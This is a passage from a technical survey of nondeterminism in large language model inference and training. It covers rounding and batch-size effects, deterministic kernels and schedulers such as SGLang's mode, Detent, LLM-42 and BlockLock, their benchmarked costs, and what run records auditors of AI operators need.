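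For example, three cores might have partial sums of 10.0, 0.04 and 0.04, again with three digits. If the core with 10.0 finishes first, both small numbers are lost to rounding and the total is 10.0. If it finishes last, the small numbers have already been added to make 0.08, and the total rounds to 10.1. Two runs of the same program with the same inputs on the same chip can therefore give different results. The order in which the cores finish depends on details such as which threads are waiting for memory, so recording the batch size would not help an auditor repeat the sum.

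Thinking Machines Lab says that computing a model's output normally involves no atomic additions, because a batch usually has enough rows for each core to compute complete sums. When a kernel must split a sum, most libraries combine the parts in a fixed order, either in a short second pass or by having the cores add their parts in turn.

Other papers describe split sums differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) says that in "split-K" matrix multiplication, which divides each sum among several cores, the order in which the parts are combined varies with thread scheduling. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, likewise describe the classic version of split-K as using atomic additions, but they built one that combines the parts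 in a fixed order. Both descriptions can be correct because they concern different kernels, so which one applies to a given engine depends on the kernels it runs.

### Repeating runs on unmodified engines

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, checked this for two common software libraries, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers. The tests ran the unmodified software on NVIDIA chips rented from two cloud companies, without special settings for repeatability. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens and, in Transformers, some of the model's internal values. When comparing decoding, Cankaya made every run continue with the same tokens, so that an early difference could not change the text that later steps built on.

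Repeated runs gave identical bits once Cankaya had fixed:

- the chip model
- the versions of the software, including the attention code
- the format of the weights and the kernel that reads them
- the number of chips that share the work within each layer (tensor parallelism)
- the batch size.

In one set of tests, Cankaya ran the same prompt ten times on each of seven NVIDIA products, at three batch sizes, and found no variation within any product. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also agreed exactly, so differences between individual chips of the same model did not affect the output. Giving each chip a different group of layers, instead of a share of every layer, had no effect either.

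In these experiments, the number of other requests in the batch affected the output, but their content never did. If this holds generally, an operator could give an auditor what is needed to repeat one customer's request without revealing what other customers wrote. However, the batch-size comparisons that Cankaya tabulates used Qwen2.5-7B, which does not route tokens to different sub-networks. They therefore do not settle the concern Baker and colleagues raised about models whose routing depends on the rest of the batch.

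The exceptions came from certain models with integer weights. To save memory, operators often quantise a model, which means storing its weights in a shorter format such as 4-bit integers. A dequantisation kernel then has to turn the integers back into floating-point numbers during the calculation. Cankaya tested Qwen3-8B in two quantised formats, AWQ and GPTQ:

| Format and kernel | Did repeated runs match? |
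|---|---|
| AWQ | Yes |
| GPTQ with the Marlin kernel | Yes |
| GPTQ with Marlin switched off, so that vLLM used the exllama kernel | No |

The exllama kernel's source code contains atomic additions. Only the kernel changed, not the model or the format, which is strong evidence that the kernel caused the differing outputs. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also gave different outputs for the same prompt, and Cankaya traced this to its 4-bit dequantisation.

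The older explanation therefore holds for kernels that use atomic additions, which are uncommon in inference but more of a concern in training. The newer one covers the ordinary case, in which a server gives the same output for the same set of requests but customers cannot control who else is using it. The difference matters to an auditor because a run record can include the batch size, but ordinary logs do not include the order in which thousands of threads finished. Recording the weight format is also not enough, since GPTQ was repeatable with one kernel and not with the other.

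### Which differences are largest

Cankaya gives a rough ranking of the sources of difference, from largest to smallest:

1. the format of the weights and the numerical precision
2. the attention code
3. the chip model
4. the remaining factors, such as whether the engine computes a token in prefill or decode, the batch size and the degree of tensor parallelism.

Cankaya also measured which of these an auditor could detect using a different chip from the operator's. Cankaya changed one setting while also moving from an A100 to an H100 (or, for the attention code, in both directions), then divided the resulting difference by the difference the move alone produced. A ratio near 1 means the setting's effect can't be distinguished from the chip's.

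| Setting changed | Ratio in prefill | Ratio in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format (AWQ or GPTQ) | 26.7 | 21.0 |
| Attention code | 10.5 | 5.0 |
| Batch size (nine sizes from 1 to 17) | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| Marlin kernel on or off | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Tensor parallelism (1, 2 or 4 chips) | 0.90 | not given |

The rows come from different models and engines, so small differences between the ratios mean little. Still, an auditor with the wrong chip could tell if the operator had used another weight format, but not if it had misreported the batch size.

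Batch size comes near the bottom of this ranking, although Thinking Machines Lab attributed all the variation in the Feynman answers to it. The two findings are compatible because batch size, despite its small effect on the numbers, changes constantly on a working server, while the weight format, attention code and chip stay the same between one customer's attempts.

An auditor with the same chip and software could compare outputs bit for bit and so detect much smaller discrepancies, but some falsely reported batch sizes would still pass. Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, sometimes gave identical results in decode. In prefill, all the tested batch sizes gave identical results once prompts were longer than about 4,000 tokens. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty observed the same effect in a smaller model. With 512-token texts, batches of 8, 16 and 32 all matched the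 solo run, but with 384-token texts only the batch of 32 did. A laboratory that tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that its system was batch-invariant.

Cankaya adds that if the engine mixes prefill and decode in the same step, operators must log each request's phase and length as well as the batch size. These tests used batches of known size rather than live traffic. On a busy server, the engine may also chunk prompts and reuse cached results, as Qin and colleagues pointed out, so operators would probably have to record those choices too.

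### What rounding does to test scores

In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, later presented at the NeurIPS conference, Yuan and colleagues examined how much all this matters to researchers who compare models. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They ran each model in vLLM under 12 configurations, combining two GPU types (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32).

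They repeated the whole experiment in three number formats. BF16, the usual choice for large models, stores 7 binary digits after the leading digit. FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. The table gives the results for one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Measure across the 12 configurations | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
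|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy, AIME'24 (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of answer length, AIME'24 (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, MATH500 (percentage points) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| MATH500 problems with at least two different answers | 99.6% | 86.0% | 5.8% |
| Average position of the first difference, MATH500 (token) | 65 | 395 | 1,826 |

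(For the FP32 share of differing answers, the body of the paper gives 2.2% and its appendix 5.8%.)

Yuan and colleagues summarise these results as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configuration can be larger. On six A100 configurations in BF16, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 37% to 53%. A researcher could easily mistake a gap that large for an improvement in the model.

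Much of this is due to the small size of the test, in which each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was only about one point, even though nearly every answer differed somewhere. Most of the changes evidently did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A scientist can therefore get a stable score by using more problems, but this would not help an auditor who needs identical text.

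Results varied less for the models that did not write long chains of thought. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME'24, the standard deviation was 1.7 points for the score and 211 tokens for output length. Part of the difference in length variation may be due to the set-up, since reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

The study is less informative about which setting causes the variation. In the L40S tests, the probabilities usually varied more with four GPUs than with two, but on the A100 the opposite was often true. They also tended to vary slightly more with small batches than with large ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that large batches limit the build-up of rounding errors, but they did not test this separately. They also compared different configurations instead of repeating the same one, so their results fit both the older explanation and the newer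 one.

Sampling tokens at random and averaging over several runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a temperature of 0.7, the same reasoning model's BF16 scores on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations when each score averaged 16 runs, and 0.4 points when each averaged 64. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting several runs with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

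*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each agent evaluation ten times and reports that setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between runs. For an agent built on Qwen3-32B, the variation rose from 0.7% at a temperature of 0.6 to 1.2% at zero.

Sometimes outputs differ because the prompt itself has changed. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama-3.2 inserts the current date into the model's instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the answers differed between chips for this reason alone. A run record therefore has to contain the exact text that reached the model, as Hydari and Iqbal recommended for agents.

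### Near ties and the LayerCast remedy

Tiny errors can change so many answers because models often rate two possible next tokens as almost equally likely. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another configuration, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. All 62 changes that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found occurred among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were closest. *MarginGate* (2026) likewise found that batching rarely changes a token, and that these changes occur at near ties.

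Cooper and colleagues turned this into a formula. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits, which makes the top token e^g times as likely as the runner-up. Let Δ be the amount by which a change of chip shifts that gap. The token changes only if the shift is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction, which it does about half the time:

p = ½ × P(g < |Δ|)

An answer of L tokens then differs somewhere with probability

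1 − (1 − p)^L.

In Cooper and colleagues' data, the share of positions with a gap smaller than some small value x was roughly 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. With a middle value of 0.1x and the median BF16 shift between chips of 0.063, the chance p of a change at each token is about 0.003. A 500-token answer then has a 79% chance of changing, and a 5,000-token answer is almost certain to change. This estimate is rough because it uses the median shift instead of the full range. When Cooper and colleagues used all their measurements, their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the observed rate.

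The formula also shows why extra precision reduces the number of tokens that change but never brings it to zero. If the errors become ten times smaller, about a tenth as many tokens change.

LayerCast, the remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, reduces the size of the errors. Running a model entirely in FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast stores most of the weights in BF16, converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before the multiplication, and does all the arithmetic in FP32. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

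On the six A100 configurations where BF16 scores ranged from 37% to 53%, LayerCast scored 43.3% every time. Yuan and colleagues report that answers differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems. Cooper and colleagues independently tested LayerCast with three models and four benchmarks on the A100, L40S and H100, and got even better results. Without any fix, answers differed between at least two of the chips on 31% to 100% of problems. With LayerCast, the highest figure was 0.51%, and seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark showed no differences.

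LayerCast does not keep the order of addition constant, however. Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two tokens was bit-identical on the A100 and L40S at only 4% of positions, and that a different batch size still changed the bits. These differences were usually too small to change the text. LayerCast also creates a temporary FP32 copy of each weight matrix every time it runs the model, so the chip reads as much weight data as in full FP32.

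A researcher may well be satisfied with this, but even a 0.5% mismatch rate is awkward for an auditor. An audit of 3,200 checks would produce about 16 mismatches even if the operator were honest, and the auditor would have to decide how to interpret them.

### Closed models and other hardware

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models on a few NVIDIA chips. Yuan and colleagues used at most four GPUs and note that models with more than 70 billion weights might behave differently. Thinking Machines Lab and Cankaya included larger models, but nobody has published a similar test on the thousands of chips behind a major commercial service.

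Thinking Machines Lab argues that servers with ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips will also give answers that depend on the batch size, but it offers no measurements. On an Apple computer, however, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the operation they tested gave identical bits whatever the batch size. They conclude that the dependence results from how programmers write kernels and is not inevitable in floating-point arithmetic.

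Outsiders can measure how often a closed model's outputs differ, but they cannot determine why. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) sent the same prompts repeatedly at temperature zero and got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, compared with 9% from the open model llama3.1-8b. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) collected thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed seeds and found that they differed at only a small number of token positions. Near ties between candidate tokens would produce this pattern. But customers cannot see the batch size, chip or kernel, or tell whether the company updated its software between two requests.

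## Benchmarks of deterministic inference and its cost

Engineers have found three ways to make a busy server's answers repeatable. They can write kernels that always add numbers in the same order, control the shape of the batches sent to ordinary kernels, or leave the engine unchanged and log enough detail for an auditor to recreate each batch. The methods differ in how much they slow the server and in what an auditor can learn from a matching output.

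### Kernels that ignore the batch

*God Does Not Play Dice* gives a formal definition of a batch-invariant kernel. Take a kernel K and any two batches, B and B′, that contain the same request, at position i in the first and j in the second. The kernel is batch-invariant if, bit for bit,

K(B)ᵢ = K(B′)ⱼ.

The rule covers the request's position in the batch as well as the other requests in it. Thinking Machines Lab notes that in most matrix-multiplication kernels, a row's result already does not depend on its position in the batch, though it does depend on the batch size.

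Such a kernel normally cuts its output into square tiles and gives each tile to one core, which computes each sum in the tile in full. With tiles of 128 by 128, an output of 1,024 by 1,024 has only 64 tiles, while an H100 has more than 100 cores. Libraries use the idle cores through split-K, which divides each sum among several cores. Thinking Machines Lab avoided split-K and used a single kernel configuration for every batch size, which also fixes the chip instruction that multiplies the tiles. Small batches lose the most speed, since an instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32. Large models usually have weight matrices wide enough to supply plenty of tiles, which limits the slowdown.

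Attention is harder to make deterministic. To produce one new token, the model sums over every earlier token in the KV cache, which would take a single core too long for a long text. Engines therefore split the sum into pieces, and the number of pieces depends on how many cores they need to fill. For 1,000 cached tokens, they might use four pieces of 250 on a quiet server and fewer, larger pieces on a busy one. Thinking Machines Lab fixed the piece size at 256 tokens, so 1,000 tokens split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever the load.

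The kernel must also treat cached and new tokens as one continuous list. Suppose it works in blocks of 32 and has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. If it handles them separately, the cached tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two, whereas all 128 together take four, so the sums come out differently.

SGLang gained a deterministic mode later in the same month, September 2025. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, from LMSYS, the research organisation that publishes SGLang's blog, describes two changes besides those to the kernels. The first concerns long prompts, which SGLang processes in chunks. By default, it fills each chunk to its limit, for example 8,192 tokens. If two users each send 6,000 tokens, the first chunk has room for only 2,192 tokens of the second prompt, so SGLang cuts the prompt there. A first prompt of a different length would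 move the cut. The deterministic mode cuts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens, so it takes the first 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next chunk.

The other change makes random sampling repeatable. SGLang uses the request's seed to compute a pseudorandom number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If these numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, SGLang picks each token with the correct probability. The choice should then depend only on the logits and the seed.

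LMSYS tested SGLang's deterministic mode with 50 trials of each prompt in changing batches. Ordinary SGLang produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one. However, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) later found in *Detent* that seeded sampling could still vary. Seeded outputs stayed the same when every request in the batch used plain temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 tests in which one other request used greedy decoding or top-p, a common sampling filter. An operator could therefore switch on the deterministic mode and still fail an audit because of another customer's settings.

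At launch, SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token, on one or two GPUs. When two GPUs share a layer, their two partial sums need only one addition, so the order cannot vary. With more GPUs, the engine has to fix the order in which it combines the partial sums. The mode could also run on AMD chips through kernels written in Triton. Support has since widened, and vLLM has a similar mode. Xin and colleagues ran both modes on four H100s with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Both modes passed every test of batch invariance with greedy decoding.

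### DeepSeek-V4's kernel libraries

The Chinese company DeepSeek built repeatability into a much larger system. Its April 2026 technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, covers two mixture-of-experts models, the larger with 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek wanted bit-for-bit identical results across pre-training, later training and inference, mainly to make debugging easier and keep the model's behaviour consistent between stages.

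DeepSeek normally computes attention during decoding by giving each sequence to one core. This can leave many cores idle in the last round. On a chip with 132 cores, for example, 140 sequences need a second round that leaves 124 cores idle. DeepSeek therefore wrote a second kernel for the last round, which spreads each sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in exactly the same order as the first kernel. The cores exchange partial results through fast shared memory.

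For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own open-source library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases. It kept split-K for one multiplication with only 24 outputs per token, where a small batch would otherwise leave too many cores idle. One kernel writes each partial sum to a separate location, and a second adds them in a fixed order. DeepSeek presents this as a way to make repeated runs agree, but does not say whether the result also stays the same when the batch size changes.

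The training kernels had a different problem. In the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, conventional kernels often use atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs. For attention, DeepSeek gave each core its own buffer and then added the buffers in a fixed order. In the mixture-of-experts layers, several chips write to the same memory at once, and timing used to determine where each result was stored. DeepSeek now fixes the order beforehand and gives each sender a separate buffer.

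DeepSeek wrote most of its smaller kernels in TileLang, a language that disables fast approximations by default. Programmers can also specify an operation's rounding rule and the order of addition, so that a new kernel matches an older hand-written one bit for bit. This resembles a numerical specification, but it covers only one company's kernels.

DeepSeek describes the overhead as "minimal" overall and "negligible" for decoding attention. It also says its matrix multiplication matches or beats split-K in most major scenarios. Its account of the kernels includes no measurements to support these claims.

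Xin and colleagues put DeepGEMM and their own kernels for combining results between chips into otherwise ordinary SGLang, and GPU time per token rose by 0.6% for one model and 2.8% for the other. This gives some outside support to the claim about matrix multiplication, but they didn't test DeepSeek's attention or training kernels.

The paper's own system, Detent, builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The variation arises because the engine selects different kernels or settings depending on the batch. SGLang's and vLLM's deterministic modes prevent this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. Detent instead analyses the selection code to find the smallest set of values it must freeze. For Llama-3.1-70B, it freezes three values in attention and three in communication between chips. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs three more for its expert layers.

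Detent then tries the permitted values on sample traffic for roughly 10 to 20 minutes and keeps the fastest set. If the traffic changes, the output remains batch-invariant, but the server may become much slower. In one test on long documents, the server took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for short chats as with settings tuned for those documents, and the median wait for the first token rose from 0.24 to 4.75 seconds. Changing the settings can also change the output bits, so an auditor needs to know which settings were used.

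### Ordinary kernels on a fixed schedule

LLM-42, developed by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the fast kernels and corrects their output afterwards. It relies on the fact that most kernels add numbers in the same way whenever the batch has the same shape. For a request that needs determinism, it works as follows:

1. The engine generates a set number of tokens in the usual way, in whatever batches the traffic produces, but doesn't show them to the user yet.
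2. It runs the model over these tokens again in a single pass. This pass always has the same shape, with dummy tokens added if there are too few real ones.
3. If the two versions agree, the engine releases the tokens, plus one more that the checking pass has produced.
4. If they disagree, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the checking pass's token at that point and discards the rest. Generation then resumes from there.
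5. In both cases, it overwrites the KV cache with the values from the checking pass, since matching tokens can still hide small numerical differences.

Every pass produces at least one usable token, so the process can't get stuck. Checking a short window of tokens at once uses the chip poorly, but a single mismatch in a long window means more work is lost. The engine had to recompute about 7% of tokens with 32-token windows and about 46% with 256-token windows. Gond and colleagues therefore check small windows from several requests together, for instance 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

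Each check in the prototype briefly pauses all other requests. The engine also can't reuse cached results between turns of a conversation, because it computes prompts and replies differently.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second pass by fixing the batch's shape from the start. In the Rows version, every batch has the same number of requests, each in a row whose fixed width is a multiple of 64 tokens, and the software pads the unused space. The protected request stays in the same row, and the kernels always receive the same shape, whatever the other rows contain. The Pack version joins the prompts end to end, with the protected one last. For example, two prompts of 180 and 192 tokens in a block of 384 leave 12 positions for filler. If the first prompt is shorter, extra filler keeps the protected prompt in the same position.

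The method needs kernels that give repeatable results for a fixed shape and an exact copy of the cache when decoding begins. Qi and colleagues tested it on three types of NVIDIA GPU, changing the neighbouring requests ten times in each of 1,316 single-GPU conditions. Two runs gave the same text in 52.59% of comparisons with ordinary padding and in all comparisons with either version of BlockLock. However, all five models were dense, they timed prepared groups of requests instead of live traffic, and the guarantee holds for one batch size only.

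*CoRun* (2026) introduced an earlier scheduler that processes each prompt alone and then decodes in a fixed number of slots, 256 in its published tests. Qi and colleagues' recreation of this scheduler took more than three times as long as BlockLock-Rows on groups of four requests. This comparison put CoRun at a disadvantage because 252 of its slots were empty, and a busy server would fill more of them.

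### What a run record has to contain

Logging doesn't slow the arithmetic, because the operator keeps its ordinary kernels and schedule. The log needs the entries that Cankaya identified: the chip model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips for prefill and for decode, the software versions and any custom kernels, and the batch size at every step. The batch size adds only one integer to the log per decode step. These entries cover only the arithmetic that produces the logits, so the auditor also needs the sampling settings and the seed to reproduce the text.

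Qi and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on an H100 with a single prompt in each batch, and ordinary software gave three different answers in three runs. PyTorch had automatically chosen an attention kernel from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. The answers became identical when they disabled that kernel and a reduced-precision number format called TF32. They made only ten runs with the default settings and did not identify the cause inside the kernel, but the result conflicts with Cankaya's conclusion that modern engines are repeatable apart from a few kernels for integer weights. The software entry in a record should therefore name the kernels that ran, since the PyTorch version does not determine them.

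Operators that use one of the modified engines have to log other settings:

| Method | Additional entries in the run record |
|---|---|
| Fixed attention pieces (SGLang) | Size of the pieces and where long prompts may be cut |
| Detent | The frozen values and the time of any change |
| LLM-42 | Which requests had determinism switched on; size and grouping of the checks |
| BlockLock | Batch size, row width and the request's row |

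With fully batch-invariant kernels, the auditor no longer needs the batch size. Cankaya suggests that operators store a hash of one late value, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text, rather than all the model's internal values. Almost everything earlier in the computation feeds into that value, so an earlier change will nearly always alter the hash.

Most of the work created by logging falls on the auditor, who has to recreate a batch of the right size even to check one request in it. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests, in 50 batches of 64 with about 6,000 tokens per request, would take 3.8 billion billion operations for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. That is about one hundred-thousandth of the computation for a day's traffic on OpenRouter, which routes users' requests to many models. But if an operator's false records are concentrated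 in a few batches, checking 64 requests from one batch reveals less than checking 64 chosen separately.

### What the benchmarks measured

The published costs range from almost nothing to a tenfold increase, partly because they measure different things:

| Source and system | Model and chip | Workload | Result against ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, matrix multiplication alone | Not given | Various batch sizes | About 20% lower performance |
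| Thinking Machines Lab, whole vLLM server | Qwen3-8B, one GPU | 1,000 replies of 90–110 tokens | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS, SGLang | Qwen3-8B, one H200 | 256 requests, 1,024–8,192 tokens in and out | 24–46% longer, average 34.35% |
| Gond and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab's matrix multiplication | A layer of Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | Peak speed | 194 instead of 527 trillion operations a second |
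| Gond and colleagues, SGLang | Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 11 requests, one needing determinism | About 415 instead of 931 tokens a second |
| Gond and colleagues, LLM-42 | Same | Same | 911 instead of 931 tokens a second |
| Qi and colleagues, vLLM | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Groups of 4, 64 tokens each | 118–150% longer |
| Qi and colleagues, BlockLock-Rows in vLLM | Same | Same | 4–10% longer |
| Xin and colleagues, SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, four H100s | Chats and long documents at several loads | 1.59–6.34 times the time per token |
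| Xin and colleagues, vLLM | Same | Same | 2.83–10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, Detent | Same | Same | 1.01–1.22 times |

Two published figures for the performance loss from deterministic inference, 20% and 61.5%, come from the same Thinking Machines Lab blog post. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20%, which is for matrix multiplication alone. LMSYS cites a slowdown of 61.5%, which is for the whole server. The server took 42 seconds instead of 26, equivalent to 38% less throughput, so Cankaya's figure is about half the loss for a complete system. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds. Thinking Machines Lab put little effort into speed and attributes much of the slowdown to a poorly optimised link between vLLM and its attention kernel.

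LMSYS's 34.35% slowdown is an average of six results, from two attention kernels at three text lengths. It excludes the Triton version, which was 45% to 55% slower and was the one that ran on AMD chips. LMSYS also used much longer texts than Thinking Machines Lab, so the two percentages do not show how much faster SGLang's approach is.

Gond and colleagues measured a 63% loss in peak speed, on one layer of one model, for the same type of matrix kernel that Thinking Machines Lab had found to be 20% slower. They note that the kernel doesn't use several features of newer NVIDIA chips. Thinking Machines Lab gave a similar caveat about its own test.

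The highest figures come from servers under heavy load. Xin and colleagues sent requests at up to the maximum rate the ordinary engine could handle. A slower engine can't keep up with that rate, so its queue of requests keeps growing. When they matched the load to each system's capacity, the deterministic modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases they tested.

These numbers also go out of date quickly. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in the version they used as in the older one Gond and colleagues had used.

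BlockLock's overhead depends on how well the requests fit their rows. In PyTorch, it averaged under 1% on eight standard test sets, but rose to 12% with rows of 4,096 tokens and short replies, and to 43.5% for one group of real prompts of varied length.

### Does every request need it?

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels turn determinism into "a fixed tax paid by every request". In their example, ten customers who don't care about repeatability lose more than half their speed because an eleventh wants it. They expect only a small share of traffic to need determinism, such as evaluations, safety audits and software tests, and they consider variety an advantage in creative work. They also argue that engineers would have to maintain a second set of kernels as chips and models change. LLM-42 lets users choose determinism for individual requests. On a set of ordinary chats,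 with 10% of requests deterministic, its throughput was 33% higher than that of SGLang's deterministic mode.

Xin and colleagues reply that the overhead comes from slow kernels and that determinism itself adds little. They tested Detent against LLM-42 with Llama-3.1-8B on a single H100. Detent made every request deterministic and raised the median response time by 3.5% to 5.1%. LLM-42 was 15% to 20% slower than Detent even when only 2% of its requests were deterministic. In one case, processing long documents in bulk with at most 20% of requests deterministic, LLM-42 had 0.4% to 2.6% higher throughput than Detent.

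This is a strong reply, but it comes from Detent's own developers, who had to adapt LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang. One of their planned checks, that the adapted version was as fast as the original, failed by 44%. They traced the failure to a faulty comparison, changed the check after seeing the data, and then passed it. An independent test would be stronger evidence.

Deterministic inference can still produce varied answers. With seeded sampling, a new seed gives a new answer, and the old seed brings back the old one. Determinism also doesn't appear to make answers worse. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Detent and of SGLang's deterministic mode differed by at most about half a percentage point, which is within the range of chance. Ordinary SGLang was similarly accurate overall, but when the load changed, Qwen3-30B-A3B running on it gave different text on 790 problems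 and a different final answer on 33.

Maintenance remains a burden because someone has to rewrite each engine's selection code in Detent's language before Detent can analyse it. *God Does Not Play Dice* describes an attempt to have AI agents write fast batch-invariant kernels, which might eventually reduce the work.

Selective determinism has a more basic weakness for auditing, which is that a dishonest operator can leave forbidden requests unmarked so that they aren't repeatable. An auditor would then need determinism for all traffic, or a log of the batches behind the unmarked requests. The relevant results for LLM-42 are therefore those with all requests marked. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight bulk workloads and 6% slower on the other. In Xin and colleagues' test with live traffic, its median response time was 3.9 to 5.1 times Detent's.

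### What a matching output can hide

An operator could carry out forbidden work by adding an undeclared request to a declared batch. With ordinary kernels, an auditor can sometimes detect this. If the operator reports a batch of eight but runs nine, the rounding will often differ from the auditor's rerun with eight, although long prompts and neighbouring batch sizes can give the same bits. Cankaya points out that batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence, so the batch size cannot be detected from the outputs alone.

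| Method | What the auditor reruns | What a match leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | The request alone | How many other requests there were |
| LLM-42 | A marked request, with the same checking pass | The batches that produced the first draft; anything about unmarked requests |
| BlockLock | The request in the same fixed shape | Whether the other rows held customers' requests, padding or hidden work |
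| Logging with ordinary kernels | The request in a batch of the recorded size | What the other requests contained |

By design, BlockLock gives the protected request the same output bits whatever fills the rest of the batch, so no one can tell from that output whether the "padding" was really padding.

Cankaya suggests that a rule could require operators to use kernels that are *not* invariant to whatever the auditor wants to check. An operator that logged false batch sizes would then risk a mismatch. But this rule would exclude the kernels that let an auditor rerun a request alone, and it would preserve only partial evidence. The alternative is to allow batch-invariant kernels and look for hidden requests by other means, such as the network taps Cankaya has proposed elsewhere. Taps could help because the results of hidden work usually have to leave the building.

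## Experiments on repeating training and research runs

To repeat one chat reply, an auditor needs the model, the prompt and a short list of settings. Repeating a training run is much harder, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. In a typical step, the model processes a batch of examples (the forward pass), the software calculates how each weight should change to reduce the errors (the backward pass), and an optimiser applies the changes. A rounding difference in the first step affects every later step, and the original and repeated models tend to drift further apart as training continues.

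### Where training runs diverge

The backward pass is harder to make deterministic than the forward pass. Many tokens contribute to each weight's gradient, the number the optimiser uses to update that weight. Cores working on different tokens must therefore combine their results, and atomic addition is a quick way to do so. Cankaya points to atomic additions in the backward pass of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention library, on some code paths for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. The same code has a deterministic option that makes the cores add their results in a fixed order. Kernels for the backward pass of normalisation can also use atomic additions, and DeepSeek replaced such kernels in its own training software.

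Training also adds numbers across chips. Operators often give each group of chips different examples and then sum the gradients across groups. The result can depend on the order in which the communication software adds the gradients, so an auditor with fewer chips may get different bits.

Long runs also stop when a machine fails, and the operator restarts them from the last checkpoint. The run continues exactly as before only if that checkpoint includes the optimiser's internal values, the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. Resuming on a different number of chips can also change the order in which numbers are added. An undetected hardware error does more damage in training than in a chat service, where it might spoil one reply, because the wrong value affects all later steps.

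Researchers have overcome these problems for smaller models. Hatta cites a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, who recorded the random numbers, replaced the operations whose results varied, and reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. Hatta also notes that, according to PyTorch's guidance, training is repeatable only on the same platform and software release.

### Two matching reinforcement-learning runs

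In September 2025, LMSYS and the developers of slime, an open-source training framework, tried to repeat a reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, the model generates answers, software scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then generates the next set of answers. Because the model trains on its own answers, the training data will vary if the inference engine's output depends on batch size. Repeating a run therefore requires both inference and training to be deterministic.

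The team first used SGLang's deterministic mode for the answers and left the training software alone. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B gave identical answers and identical loss values (a measure of error) for the first iterations. To make the whole run repeatable, the team then changed these training settings:

| Component | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Version 2 instead of 3 | Makes the backward pass deterministic |
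| Megatron, NVIDIA's framework for training large models | Deterministic mode | Selects repeatable operations |
| NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between chips | "Ring" algorithm only | Keeps the same pattern of addition |
| Transformer Engine, NVIDIA's kernels for language models | Non-deterministic algorithms forbidden | Excludes kernels that vary between runs |
| cuBLAS | Fixed workspace | Stops the library from varying its use of temporary memory |
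| PyTorch | Deterministic algorithms only | Stops with an error if an operation has no repeatable version |

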